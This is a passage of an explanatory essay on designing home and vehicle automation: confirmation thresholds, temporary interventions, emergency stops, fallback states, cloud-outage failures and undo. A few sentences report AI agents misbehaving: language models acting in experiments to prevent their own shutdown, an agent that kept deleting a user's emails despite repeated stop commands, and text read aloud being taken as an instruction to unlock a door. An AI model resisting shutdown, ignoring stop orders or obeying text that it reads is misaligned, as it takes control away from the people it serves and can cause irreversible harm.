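| Door, but the person approves half of the unwanted requests | −4.00 | −1.625 | 0 | Wait |

The system's confidence is the same in the first two rows, and only the consequences of a mistake differ. Confidence alone is therefore not enough to decide whether the system should act.

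When the system can act, ask or wait, two thresholds separate the options, as Horvitz also found. Asking is better than waiting when p is above q / B, and acting is better than asking when p is above 1 − q / C. The system should therefore ask about the light when its confidence is between 10 and 90 per cent, and about the door when it is between 10 and roughly 99.9 per cent.

It would be hard to confirm that a household system is right 99.9 per cent of the time when it unlocks the door. Even if it made no mistakes, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 unlockings. A fixed rule that the system always asks before unlocking the door is simpler, and residents can know it in advance. A rough estimate is enough for lamps and blinds, because an error does little harm.

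How bad each mistake is also depends on the situation. An unwanted action is worse for someone who is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, while a missed action is worse for someone in a hurry, which lowers it. Horvitz measured how long people read an email before they accepted help with scheduling. The time grew with the length of the message, slowly at first, then faster, then hardly at all. LookOut used this relationship to decide how long to wait before offering help. A home system could wait to ask about tomorrow's heating until a resident finishes a phone call.

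Horvitz (2007) adds that a system may pause to gather more information through dialogue or additional sensing. In the living room, a second sensor might detect that the friend is there without disturbing her. The system can also do less when it is unsure. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing and left the user to finish. Likewise, a system that isn't sure whether the room is empty could dim the lamp by half.

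The slow fade is also a kind of question, with silence taken as a yes. That is acceptable for a lamp because nobody is harmed if the friend is slow to react. By contrast, when LookOut's animated assistant received no answer, it apologised and disappeared without making an appointment. Similarly, a system that asks whether to unlock a door and receives no answer should leave it locked.

### When people approve without reading

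The value of asking depends on whether people consider the question. If a system asks when it is 95 per cent confident, a resident who approves every request without reading it will be right 19 times out of 20. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop checking requests because they come often and are nearly always harmless. Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's suggestions, makes this tendency worse.

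If e is the share of unwanted requests that the person approves by mistake, the value of asking falls to:

pB − q − (1 − p)eC

If the resident wrongly approves half of the unwanted requests (e = 0.5), the value of asking about the door is 0.95 − 0.10 − 2.475 = −1.625, and leaving the door alone becomes the best choice. Asking about the door is worthwhile only if the resident wrongly approves fewer than about 17 per cent of the unwanted requests. For the light, an e of 0.5 lowers the value of asking only from 0.85 to 0.825.

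Better guesses would help too. At 99 per cent confidence, asking about the door would be worth 0.395 even if the resident approved half of the unwanted requests. However, only one request in a hundred would then be unwanted, so she might check even less carefully than before.

The most useful remedy is to ask only when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. In the example, asking about the light is worth only 0.05 less than acting, but asking every time can do more harm later, because a resident who has said yes to twenty questions about lamps may say yes to the one about the door out of habit. Making actions easy to undo reduces C, so the system needs to ask less often. A standing permission covers future actions of the same kind, so the system doesn't ask about them and the resident no longer gets to check each one.

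A designer has to judge an action's risk by its context as well as the type of command. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI systems that operate ordinary software. A mouse click is a minor action in itself, but it is high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. In a home, "turn on" may be harmless for a lamp and dangerous for a heater with a blanket over it. The designer has to consider what the device can do in that room, who could be hurt and whether anyone could undo the harm.

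This could lead to a long list of exceptions, a problem Erickson raises in *Some Problems with the Notion of Context Aware Computing*. He discusses a car whose doors lock automatically. Another rule might have prevented the problem he had, but the doors could still lock at a bad moment with an active dog or toddler in the car. He feared that as rules accumulate, people become less able to understand and control what is going on around them. The same applies to rules about asking. Residents can't remember forty conditions under which the system sometimes asks, but they can remember that it always asks about doors, heaters and medicine.

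Another remedy is to group requests. An evening routine that lowers four blinds and switches off six lamps needs at most one question, so it interrupts the household once instead of ten times. However, a single yes can approve actions the household doesn't want. If each of the ten actions is 95 per cent likely to be wanted, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wanted is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. About two times in five, then, a yes approves at least one unwanted action. This is tolerable for blinds and lamps, but the system should never include unlocking the back door in the group.

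The request should also state the exact action so that a resident can check it, as in "Unlock the front door now for ten minutes?" A request such as "Allow the assistant to manage access?" gives her very little information. LookOut partly did this. In manual mode, users could hold the cursor over its icon to read a summary of the action it would take, and when it filled in an appointment, they could correct the details before saving it.

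### Confirmation in assistants built on language models

A resident who asks for a "cosy" room has approved a result but not the steps towards it. She probably expects the assistant to change the lights without asking. If the model also chooses to light a gas fire, her request is weak evidence that she wants it, so the assistant should ask. The calculation therefore applies to each physical action the model chooses, even when the original request was clear.

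If the model judges whether an action is risky, the misunderstanding that leads it to choose the wrong action may also lead it to skip asking for approval. A fixed check in the surrounding software avoids this by holding every command to the lock until a person approves it. That software should also write the approval request from the command it is about to send, because the model's description of its plan may not match the action the resident gets.

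Chen and colleagues, who surveyed agents that work in browsers, on desktops and on phones, give further reasons for such checks. These agents often see only part of the current state, and what they see may be out of date by the time they act. A resident might approve unlocking the door for a courier who leaves before it unlocks, so an approval should expire quickly. The agents also read text from unvetted sources. A home assistant reading out a message that contains the words "unlock the door" could mistake them for an instruction from the resident. A separate confirmation gives her a chance to keep the door locked.

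Confirmation can also fail because the wrong person gives it. A visitor, a child or a voice on the television could say yes. A spoken PIN makes this harder, but anyone in the room may overhear it, and knowing the code doesn't show that the speaker has understood the request. Important requests therefore need both a check on who is answering and a precise description of the action. Chen and colleagues also list limits on permissions, checks while the agent is running, and ways to undo its actions. Their survey supports these measures for software in general, but it doesn't show how often a home assistant asks when it should.

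A system that asks about everything can also burden people. Patel and Chernova (2026) point out in *Robots That Take Initiative* that giving a robot its tasks can itself be a burden, and that only a robot that acts unprompted fully relieves people of it. They judge such a robot by comparing what happens with it to what would have happened without it. The robot is useful if it saves the person effort or achieves something she wanted that would not otherwise have happened. If it acts wrongly, she has to put extra effort into undoing or redoing the work.

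Earlier researchers usually tested such robots against recordings or fixed models of human behaviour. If a robot puts away a cup that its owner is still using, a recorded owner carries on as before, but a real one goes to fetch it. Patel and Chernova instead used a language model to simulate a person who adapts to what the robot does. Earlier leading methods performed far worse in this test, and some created more work than they saved. Patel and Chernova's method, which learns a person's goals by observing routines, did much better. Because the person was simulated, the test can show that a robot creates extra work, but not how soon a real household would lose patience and switch it off.

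## Temporary intervention in a running process

People who lose patience with an automatic system often switch it off and lose its help in the situations it handles well. In 2017 Schmidt and Herrmann proposed an alternative called joint control, in which the system makes most decisions itself and people intervene only in exceptional cases, quickly and for a limited time. Joint control relies on a person to act when she sees something the system has missed, rather than on the system to ask for approval.

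The proposal also makes designers' work easier. Nobody can list every exception in advance, and if users can handle the rare ones, designers can leave them out. Schmidt and Herrmann expect that systems could then run by themselves in more situations. But users become responsible for noticing the exceptions, which is reasonable only if they can see them coming and act in time.

### Moving between coarse and fine control

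Automation makes control coarser-grained, so people need fewer actions to get the result they want. An intervention temporarily makes control finer-grained again. In Schmidt and Herrmann's parking example, a driver makes between 60 and 300 corrections during thirty seconds of parking by hand, but takes two steps with a parking assistant.

How detailed the driver's intervention needs to be depends on the problem. If she sees a group of preschool children approaching, she can halt the parking assistant with one action until they have passed. If the space is awkward, she can take the wheel and make all the corrections herself. If her autonomous car has already driven off to look for a space, she may only want to rule out a certain area.

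Users need more information while they are in control. A driver who is steering has to see the kerb, while one who has told the car to avoid an area only needs to know where it ended up. Schmidt and Herrmann therefore want feedback to become detailed during an intervention and less prominent afterwards.

### Six principles for the interface

Schmidt and Herrmann started from the "golden rules" of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, a widely used checklist for interfaces that people operate continuously. They asked what each rule would mean for a system that people mostly leave alone, and arrived at six principles:

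1. Make automated behaviour predictable. People can tell that something has gone wrong only if they know what normally happens. If a car that always takes the same route to work takes a different one, the driver should be able to find out why and change it.
2. Show people how they can intervene. An automatic system gives them little reason to interact with it, so they may not realise that they can.
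3. Let people explore interventions safely, for example through a simulation or a preview. Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling, in *From Interaction to Intervention*, give a further reason: people rarely intervene and can't practise realistically, so they are likely to make mistakes when they do.
4. Make it easy to reverse the effects of both the automation and the intervention. People hesitate to try something that they can't take back.
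5. Demand as little attention as possible. Nobody should have to follow a process that is going well, or remember its earlier settings in order to restore them.
6. Show who controls what. A driver who brakes an autonomous car has to know whether it is still steering.

Shneiderman's rule about shortcuts changed the most. In ordinary software, shortcuts speed up frequent actions. Schmidt and Herrmann would automate those actions and keep the shortcuts for interventions, which are rare but urgent.

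### Six levels of effort

Herrmann later sorted interventions into six levels according to the mental effort they take. For each level, the table gives one example from a home or vehicle and one from a warehouse or delivery system that makes separate decisions about orders and routes.

| Level | What the person does | Home or vehicle | Separate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the process | A car stops parking until children have passed | An order waits until a storm is over |
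| 2 | Takes over in detail | A driver steers through roadworks | A user enters the special requirements of an emergency |
| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for now | A car slows down through beautiful scenery | Certain goods lose their priority |
| 4 | Experiments | A resident raises an alarm threshold to see whether the heating stops giving needless warnings | A route planner avoids one road to see whether rush-hour trips get faster |
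| 5 | Schedules a future change | The garden gets less water for several days | Certain orders wait until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Changes several linked processes | Several appliances wait until the sun is back | An order waits for a court ruling, although other deliveries depend on it |

The order comes from action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people plan actions and adjust them to feedback. Someone who pauses a process only has to plan when to resume it. Taking over in detail can draw on habits, such as steering. Changing a threshold requires anticipating the effect, and experimenting also requires watching the result and adapting. Feedback on a scheduled change comes too late to guide the person making it. When several processes are linked, people also have to consider side effects. For example, a washing machine that waits for sunshine may still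 be running when somebody wants to sleep.

An intervention in a continuous process, such as driving or heating, lasts for a limited time, while an intervention in a series of separate decisions usually applies to only one of them. For example, a clerk who halves the quantity in one order doesn't change the rule for the next order. The effects of her decision can still last, because the warehouse will be short of the goods she didn't order.

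Some systems combine both kinds. Herrmann describes factory software that monitors a pump continuously and issues a warning when fluctuating pressure suggests that the pump will fail. Each warning is a separate case. The operator can ignore a warning and keep a spare pump ready (level 1). She can also raise the threshold at which fluctuations count as a defect (level 3). Before relying on the new threshold, she can apply it to past failures to check whether the software would still have predicted them (level 4).

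Herrmann's levels are a useful list of what an interface should offer, but the ranking is less convincing. He ranks steering through roadworks for ten minutes as easier than choosing a lower speed, though it may well be more tiring. He also counts the command "slow down" as level 2 and a lower speed through beautiful scenery as level 3, yet a driver might use the same words for both. The ranking measures planning but not how long someone has to concentrate or how quickly she must act.

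### How the automation resumes

An intervention interface needs at least two states, automatic and intervened. A person moves the system from automatic to intervened by choosing what to change and for how long. It returns to automatic when a timer runs out, when a specified event occurs or when somebody gives a command. If all three are available, the intervention ends at the earliest of them:

end = min(timer, event, command)

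An emergency stop adds a third state, in which the process is off until somebody deliberately restarts it. Herrmann contrasts emergency stops with interventions because restarting can be slow and expensive, so people avoid the stop button and let a faulty process continue or find a way around it. During an intervention, the system stays active in the background, so it can keep sensing and recording, and take over again immediately. It might even be configured to end an intervention that is becoming dangerous. An emergency stop is still necessary, because a machine that has caught someone's sleeve shouldn't resume by itself after five minutes.

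*Intervention and EUD* (Herrmann, Lentzsch and Degeling, 2019) relates interventions to the changes users make to their own software. Its example of a fall detector under an older person's carpet shows why it matters how an intervention ends. When the grandchildren visit and jump around, somebody turns the detector off to prevent false alarms. If nobody turns it on again, the person may fall a week later without anyone noticing. A pause that ends when the person is alone again would prevent this. This depends on a sensor that can tell when the grandchildren have left, so the pause should also have a timer in case the sensor fails.

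An interface can also limit how often people intervene. In another of the paper's examples, the person has one minute after an alarm to cancel it with a five-digit code, and can do so only once an hour. She can instead open a half-hour video link so that an employee of the monitoring service can see that she is well. The code is quicker and more private, but the video link protects her better if she is confused and wrongly believes she is unhurt.

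### One evening's heating

Many central heating systems offer a simple intervention, the party button, which keeps the whole house warm for one night before the normal settings return the next day. Herrmann and colleagues point out that a fixed rule could hardly replace the button, because the occasion is exceptional and past behaviour doesn't show how long the guests will stay. Newer systems control each room separately, so a resident can limit the change to one room.

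Suppose the living room's schedule sets the temperature to 21 °C in the evening, 17 °C from 22:00 and 21 °C again from 06:00. The friend is visiting, and at 21:40 one of the adults presses "stay warm" on the living-room thermostat and turns the dial to 01:00.

| Time | What happens | What the living-room thermostat shows |
|---|---|---|
| 21:40 | The intervention starts | "21° until 01:00, then 17°", with buttons to end or extend it |
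| 22:00 | The other rooms change to their night settings | The same message |
| 00:50 | The end is near | "17° in ten minutes", with a button for one more hour |
| 01:00 | The timer runs out | "17°, normal schedule" |

The other adult, in the bedroom, sees the usual night temperature on the thermostat there. The household's shared display shows that the living room will stay warm until 01:00 and who arranged it, so he doesn't conclude the heating is broken and turn it down. The child's room is unaffected, so the thermostat there shows nothing new. The friend can read the living-room thermostat like anyone else. If she leaves at midnight, her host can press "end", and the target falls to 17 °C at once.

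The software never alters the schedule. It only places a temporary value on top of it:

target(t) = 21 °C if 21:40 ≤ t < 01:00, otherwise schedule(t)

When the intervention ends at 01:00, the software reads the schedule again and gets the right value for that time. Nobody has to remember the earlier settings, which is what Schmidt and Herrmann ask for. If the software instead restored the setting saved at 21:40, it would heat an empty room to 21 °C until morning. If the household uses the button several times a week, the schedule itself probably needs changing.

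The adult might also have chosen the whole house by accident. For this reason, Herrmann and colleagues want the effects to be visible immediately. A preview reading "all rooms" would let her correct the mistake before anyone else gets too warm to sleep.

### The truck brake that drivers switch off

Schmidt and Herrmann's most serious example of an automatic system without a temporary pause is the emergency brake assistant in heavy trucks. It warns the driver of an impending collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. As Straßgütl and Sander (2021), in *Einfluss von Notbremssystemen auf die Entwicklung von Lkw-Auffahrunfällen auf Bundesautobahnen*, explain, it relies mainly on the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the difference in speed:

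time to collision = Δx / Δv

The formula assumes that neither vehicle changes speed. Suppose a truck is travelling at 80 km/h and a car joins the motorway ten metres ahead of it at 65 km/h. The difference is about 4.2 metres per second, so a collision appears to be 2.4 seconds away. But the car is accelerating, and if it gains 1.5 metres per second every second, it matches the truck's speed after 2.8 seconds, with about four metres to spare. The gap is uncomfortable, but the truck driver can see that the car is speeding up and may not want to brake hard with traffic behind.

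Herrmann reports that some drivers switch the assistant off in such situations and occasionally forget to switch it on again. In 2017, Schmidt and Herrmann wrote that these drivers "regularly cause accidents on highways", without citing a source. In their later paper with Degeling, they wrote only that drivers frequently switch the assistants off because of false warnings. One of the two works they cited for this is Örtlund's 2017 master's thesis, *Evaluation of AEBS Real Life Performance*, which uses limited log data to assess how well the brakes of Volvo trucks perform in traffic.

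Seiniger, Heinl and colleagues (2020) found in *Lkw-Notbremsassistenzsysteme*, a report by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, that even one of the most advanced truck emergency braking systems available couldn't entirely avoid false warnings, mainly because it couldn't always recognise what the driver intended. However, they found no false warnings in undisturbed motorway driving away from roadworks.

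There is much less evidence about accidents. Seiniger and colleagues mention a study that includes at least one crash of an articulated truck whose emergency brake had reportedly been off. In a German database of closely investigated accidents, they found no truck with an assistant among the relevant rear-end crashes. That could mean the assistants work very well or that too few trucks had one.

Straßgütl and Sander used German accident statistics from 2009 to 2018 to estimate the effect of making the assistants compulsory. They compared trucks and buses that had to have one with three control groups, and found a 37 per cent reduction in the rear-end crashes that the assistants should prevent. Many such crashes still happened, but the comparison separates vehicles by equipment, so it can't show how many drivers had switched the assistant off. Other explanations for the remaining crashes include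 the assistants' technical limits. The German motoring association ADAC (2020) names inattention and short following distances as frequent causes of rear-end crashes involving trucks and buses.

Assistants that drivers forgot to switch back on have therefore plausibly contributed to accidents, and there is a report of at least one, but this is far from showing that it happens regularly. The 37 per cent reduction is a better argument for keeping the assistant on, because it indicates how much protection a driver gives up by switching it off.

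The rules that Seiniger and colleagues examined already required the assistant to reactivate whenever the engine started. This ties resumption to an event that may not happen for hours. A driver who switches the assistant off at a junction and keeps going for four hours at 80 km/h covers 320 kilometres without it. If the assistant resumed after a two-minute pause, the driver would cover less than three kilometres without it.

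Herrmann proposes a button that pauses the assistant for a preset time and signals when it is active again. Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling would also make it hard to pause the assistant repeatedly. They suggest that some interventions might need two people to start but only one to end, which could work in a control room but not for a driver alone in a cab. Seiniger and colleagues recommend letting drivers switch the assistant off only in situations where it is prone to errors, with speed as a possible criterion, rather than limiting how long it stays off. That would keep the assistant on during fast motorway driving, where a rear-end crash does the most damage. A timer could limit how long it stays off in slower situations.

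### What has been tested

Herrmann derived his six levels by analysis and did not run an experiment. He argues that intervention interfaces are hard to study empirically because only single features such as the party button exist, so there is no complete interface to test, and because the problems that call for an intervention are too rare and unpredictable to reproduce in a laboratory.

Papers published since the 2017 proposal have continued the discussion without settling it. In *Control, Intervention, or Autonomy?*, Auda, Schneegass and Faltaous (2018) suggested letting cleaning robots work almost alone and having people intervene in lighting and heating, but keeping door locks under direct control because of the risk to privacy. They planned large-scale surveys of what people prefer, but the paper reports no user study. *Intervening, Teaming, Delegating*, a workshop proposal by Fröhlich,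 Baldauf and colleagues (2023), still listed as an open question how a system should ask people to take over.

*The everyday enactment of interfaces*, by van Beek, Giaccardi and colleagues, studies conflicts between what residents find appropriate and what their technology does. The paper observes that earlier research on homes has often aimed at smooth experiences, through screens and better predictions. That leaves less attention for what people do when a prediction is wrong.

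The difficulties Herrmann describes apply to a complete interface, but researchers could test parts of one now. They could give some households a heating system with an on/off switch and others the same system with a pause that expires, then count the hours the automation is off when nobody wants it off. In driving simulators, they can stage a rare event as often as an experiment requires. Such studies would also show how often the pause itself causes problems.

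### Ambiguous gestures, hidden options and early endings

Schmidt and Herrmann point out that familiar controls become ambiguous in an automated car. A driver who presses the accelerator and then lifts her foot may want to slow down, or may want the car to choose its own speed again. An unintended movement can also look like a command. Seiniger and colleagues considered that drivers might fall onto a pedal during emergency braking and override the brake by accident.

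Turning a thermostat's dial or telling an assistant based on a language model to "leave the heating on" is ambiguous, since either could mean tonight or every night. A reasonable default is the smaller change, in one room and for one evening, and the system should state its interpretation, as in "Living room, until 01:00". If the resident wanted more, she can correct the system with one more sentence, whereas wrongly assuming a lasting change could leave the heating on unnecessarily for a month.

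Options for intervening can also be hard to find. Schmidt and Herrmann want people to know how they can intervene, but they also want to minimise demands on their attention, and a wall covered in buttons would defeat that aim. Putting everything in a phone app keeps the wall clear but makes intervening too slow. Auda and colleagues note that someone who only wants to switch a light has to fetch the phone, unlock it and pick the right app. Herrmann wants intervention controls to be as quick to reach as an emergency stop, possibly as a physical button. It makes sense to put urgent and simple interventions, such as a pause, on the device itself and leave schedules and experiments to the app. The button shouldn't be so easy to press that people start an intervention by accident.

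Finally, the automation may resume too early. Herrmann and colleagues regard it as an advantage that the normal process returns even if the user does nothing. This is right for a fall detector or a truck's brake, because they protect people when they are on. But if a parent pauses a robot vacuum cleaner for thirty minutes because a baby is on the floor, the baby may still be there when it restarts. A driver who has taken over at roadworks has a similar problem if the car starts steering again before the roadworks end.

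When the timer runs out, the system should therefore enter whichever state is safer if nobody is paying attention. The fall detector should switch itself back on and give a signal so that people expect alarms. The vacuum cleaner should prompt someone to confirm that the floor is clear and stay where it is until they do. It may miss a day's cleaning because everyone has forgotten about it, but that is much less serious than running into the baby.

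## Stopping the system, manual control and undo

A robot vacuum cleaner can stop and wait safely until someone confirms that the baby has gone. Many other machines can't stop so easily. A heavy wheel keeps turning after its motor loses power, a raised arm may fall, and a heating element stays hot for minutes. Designers have to decide how the machine comes to rest, what condition it stays in, and what a person must do to restart it.

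### Three ways to stop a machine

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1, known in Europe as EN 60204-1, distinguishes three categories of stop. They differ in what happens to the power supply of the actuators, the motors and other parts that make a machine move. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them:

| Category | How the machine comes to rest | Power afterwards |
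|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power at once and stops without control | Off |
| 1 | It stops under control, then loses power | Off |
| 2 | It stops under control | On |

The first two categories stop a robot arm differently. In a category 0 stop, each joint may brake as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to ManualsLib's *Glossaries*. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to the path. The motors bring it to rest, and the controller removes the power after about one second, according to ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for the IRC5, an industrial robot controller. Keeping to the path matters if the arm is swinging past somebody's head, but a second may be too long if it is already pressing against that person.

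Cutting the power doesn't always stop a machine sooner. If a machine moves at speed v, a person takes r seconds to press the button and the machine then slows at a constant rate a, it travels:

distance = vr + v² / 2a

Suppose a delivery robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and a passer-by takes one second to react and press its stop button. If the robot's motors slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second, it travels 2.25 metres before stopping. If the button only cuts the power and the robot slows at a third of that rate, it travels 3.75 metres. Brakes that engage as soon as the power fails would shorten that distance. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts.

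wenglor's *Stop Category*, a page by a manufacturer of sensors, states that categories 0 and 1 are suitable in case of danger and that category 2 is only for changing the operating mode. A machine that still has power could move again because of a fault or a stray command. For a temporary pause this matters less, and some machines need the power to hold their position.

The American standard NFPA 79 also requires a deliberate restart after an emergency stop. It uses the same stop categories and, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, requires a reset after a category 0 stop.

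### A safe state for each device

The fallback state is the condition a device enters when it is stopped, loses its connection or cannot decide what to do. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* bases the choice of stop on a risk assessment and the machine's function. Such an assessment would give very different results for a heater, a door lock and a robot that lifts people out of bed.

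| Device | Fallback state after a stop | What the designer still has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Heater | Heating element off | Protection against frost, and cooling for the hot element |
| Door lock | Locked from outside, but easy to open from inside | A way in for residents and rescuers |
| Lifting robot | Brakes hold the person in place | A way to lower the person by hand |

Category 0 suits most heaters, because they stop producing heat without power. A fan heater may be an exception if its fan has to keep running to cool the element. Someone has to learn that the heating has stopped, because a house can't stay unheated indefinitely in winter.

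A door lock that opened whenever it lost power would let a burglar in, while one that stayed shut for everyone could trap residents in a fire. A handle that always works from the inside lets residents out while keeping the door locked from the outside, and they can get in with a mechanical key.

The lifting robot is the hardest to stop safely because, if it lost power and had no brakes, it could drop the person it was carrying. In a category 1 stop, it can slow down, engage brakes that hold without electricity and then cut the power. But nobody should hang in a sling for long, so a carer needs a crank or a battery-powered control to lower the person.

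A single button that cut the power to the whole house would therefore be a bad emergency stop, because it would turn off the light on the stairs along with the heater. The right fallback state also depends on why the system enters it. If a resident presses stop, the heater should turn off, but if the heater only loses its internet connection, it can usually follow the schedule stored in its memory.

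### A stop that does not depend on the software

A stop command given on a phone may have to pass through an app, the home's router, the manufacturer's servers and the software that controls the device. That software can't carry out the command if it has crashed, and may carry it out too late if it is overloaded. In experiments, some language models have also acted to prevent their own shutdown. A switch that physically disconnects the device's motor works in all of these cases.

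*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two incidents in which people could not stop a system from their phones. In 2017, a German man's Alexa speaker began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while he was out. The neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged the speaker. In 2026, an AI agent began deleting emails in bulk from the inbox of an alignment director at Meta. The agent was built on OpenClaw, software that carries out tasks on a person's accounts. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then she had permanently lost more than 200 emails.

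A second way to stop a system helps only if it doesn't share a weakness with the first. Suppose the stop button in an app fails in 5 per cent of emergencies and a switch on the machine fails in 1 per cent. If the causes are unrelated, both fail in 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of emergencies, or five in ten thousand. If the switch only sends a message to the same software, a single crash disables both, and the switch adds almost no protection.

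A controlled stop needs some working electronics to slow the machine down. The designer can limit this dependence by adding a separate timer that cuts the power after one second, whether or not the braking has worked. The timer doesn't need to monitor the machine, but it has to be independent of the software that may have failed, and the brakes have to hold without power.

### Connected beds during a cloud outage

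Being able to stop a device isn't enough if people still need it. On 20 October 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) failed, and owners of the Pod, a bed system made by Eight Sleep, lost control of their beds. The Pod relied on AWS, which rents computing services to other companies, to set its temperature.

The fault began at 2:48 a.m. on the US east coast. According to Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of an automatic program were updating the internet addresses of a database service. One copy checked that its plan was the newest, but was then delayed in applying it. Meanwhile, the other copy installed a newer plan, which the delayed copy then overwrote with its old one. A clean-up step then deleted the old plan and every address in it. The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers restored the addresses by hand after about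 two and a half hours. Further faults continued until the afternoon.

The beds had no offline mode and stayed at their last active setting, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Some overheated and others stopped cooling. The beds can heat up to 110 °F (about 43 °C). Another report in the database quotes a user who woke up sweating at three in the morning and could not log in to the app. The buttons on the side of the bed didn't work either. Other users reported beds stuck in an inclined position, and 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds* mentions a woman who had to unplug her bed.

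Unplugging an internet-connected bed stops the heating but doesn't lower a raised head section. A sleeper stuck half upright needs manual control, meaning a way to operate the device without the network or the maker's servers. Accounts of what went wrong come largely from users' posts, which don't show how many beds failed in each way. However, it is well established that owners lost access, because the company's chief executive apologised publicly and promised to make the beds "outage-proof".

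BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) reports that Eight Sleep began releasing an outage mode the day after the failure. The mode lets the app connect directly to the bed over Bluetooth. Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* calls this feature Backup Mode. During a cloud outage, owners can turn the bed on and off, change the temperature, lay the base flat, silence sounds, and dismiss or snooze an alarm. If only the home's Wi-Fi fails, they can also move the base to any position.

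The automatic functions remain unavailable in Backup Mode, so the bed doesn't turn itself on at bedtime or adjust its temperature to the sleeper. Owners also can't save new alarms. The app displays the mode, so people know they have to make the adjustments themselves. The bed stores its measurements and uploads them once the servers are back.

This is an improvement, but the bed still partly depends on Eight Sleep. It enters Backup Mode by itself after five minutes without Wi-Fi, but in a cloud outage the company's staff have to switch the mode on for the affected beds. Owners then have to wait until staff notice the problem and the instruction reaches the bed. They also need a charged phone. Buttons on the bed would be simpler, if they worked without contacting a server.

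Other products already allowed local control. Sleep Number, another bed maker, lets people adjust its beds without Wi-Fi by using Bluetooth within about eight feet, though only one phone can connect at a time. According to Google, residents can't operate a Nest x Yale door lock from the app when the lock is offline, but they can still use its keypad.

Manual control also works only if somebody is awake and able to use it. A person who has taken a sleeping pill may not notice that the bed is too hot. A heated bed's own electronics therefore need to lower the temperature if they have received no instruction for some time. Keeping the last active setting is convenient during a short interruption, but it is a poor fallback for heat against someone's skin.

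The engineers at AWS had more control than the sleepers, but some of their internal tools had also failed, and they had to repair these before recovery could proceed. Customers could not open support requests for almost three hours. Later that morning, another automatic function kept removing healthy servers from use, so the engineers disabled it for about four and a half hours. After the outage, AWS disabled the faulty address automation worldwide until engineers could correct it.

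### Restoring, compensating and delaying

Stopping a device prevents further effects, but earlier ones remain. Undo can mean three things, and which of them is possible depends on the action.

The simplest way to undo an action is to restore the earlier state. If software switches off a lamp by mistake, it can switch it on again, as long as it has recorded that the lamp was on. Restoring a setting doesn't always reverse the effects of the mistake, though. If a window has been open all night by mistake, closing it in the morning won't bring back the heat.

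When nobody can restore the situation, the system can compensate for the effect. For example, it can't take back the water from an unwanted lawn watering, but it can turn the sprinkler off and skip the next scheduled watering, which leaves the garden about as wet as the resident intended. Compensation requires knowing the resident's purpose. If the resident is keeping the lawn dry because a marquee is going up there, skipping the next watering doesn't help.

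The remaining option is to delay an action so that someone can cancel it before it has any effect. A grocery order might wait for an hour before the software sends it, and a deleted recording might stay in a bin for a month. How much the delay helps depends on s, the chance that someone notices and cancels an unwanted action in time. If p is again the probability that the action is wanted, C the harm if it isn't and W the average cost of waiting, a delay is worthwhile when:

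(1 − p)sC > W

For example, if an order has a 5 per cent chance of being unwanted, a mistaken order costs €40 and somebody would catch half of the mistakes within an hour, an hour's delay saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × €40 = €1 per order. Most households would wait an hour to save €1. The front door should unlock for an ambulance crew without delay, because W is very large.

Chen and colleagues also point out that two sets of commands may let a software agent do the same work yet differ greatly in how easily people can reverse the results. For example, a home assistant could have a command that deletes a recording at once, or one that only moves it to the bin. Both remove the recording from the list the resident sees, but only the second lets her restore it.

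### A routine that fails halfway

Undo becomes harder when one request starts several actions. Many smart-home systems let residents combine commands into a routine, such as "close the window, then switch on the air conditioner". If the window closes but the air conditioner doesn't respond, the room gets hotter. If the air conditioner starts but the window stays open, energy is wasted.

*Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents SafeHome, a research system that handles such failures. It applies atomicity, a concept from databases, so that either every required command in a routine takes effect or the system cancels the routine and rolls back what it has already done. Residents can mark each command as "must" or "best-effort", and only a failed must command cancels the routine.

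Suppose that a resident adds a blind to the cooling routine. The window is open, the blind is up and the air conditioner is off. Closing the window and starting the air conditioner are must commands, and lowering the blind is best-effort. On a bad afternoon, SafeHome would proceed as follows:

1. It reserves all three devices, so that no other routine can interfere.
2. It closes the window.
3. It tries to lower the blind, gets no response and continues.
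4. It tries to start the air conditioner, gets no response and cancels the routine.
5. It opens the window again, because the window was open before the routine started.
6. It reports the failure to the resident, who can run the routine again or leave things as they are.

To do this, SafeHome records each device's last settled state and the routines that have used it or will use it. When it cancels a routine, it returns a device to the state given by the previous entry in that record. If another routine has used the device since, SafeHome leaves the device as it is. Otherwise, rolling back the cooling routine could undo something another resident had asked for in the meantime.

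Some commands, such as running a sprinkler for fifteen minutes or sounding a test alarm, have no opposite. For these, SafeHome either returns the device to its earlier state, usually off, or runs an "undo-handler", a procedure that the resident has written. A handler for the sprinkler could skip the next watering.

SafeHome also needs a rule for which failures are serious enough to cancel a routine. Ahsan and colleagues offer three settings, which also determine how many routines can run at once. The last column of the table shows what happens to their original two-command routine if the window motor stops responding after the window closes but before the air conditioner starts.

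| Setting | Routines that can run at the same time | The cooling routine |
|---|---|---|
| Global strict visibility | One | SafeHome cancels it |
| Partitioned strict visibility | Those that use different devices | SafeHome cancels it only if the motor is still unresponsive at the end |
| Eventual visibility | Any whose final result matches running them one after another | It finishes |

Eventual visibility gives the most sensible result here, because the window is shut and nobody needs the motor again. Under global strict visibility, SafeHome would try to undo a routine that could have succeeded, and it couldn't reopen the window while the motor was unresponsive.

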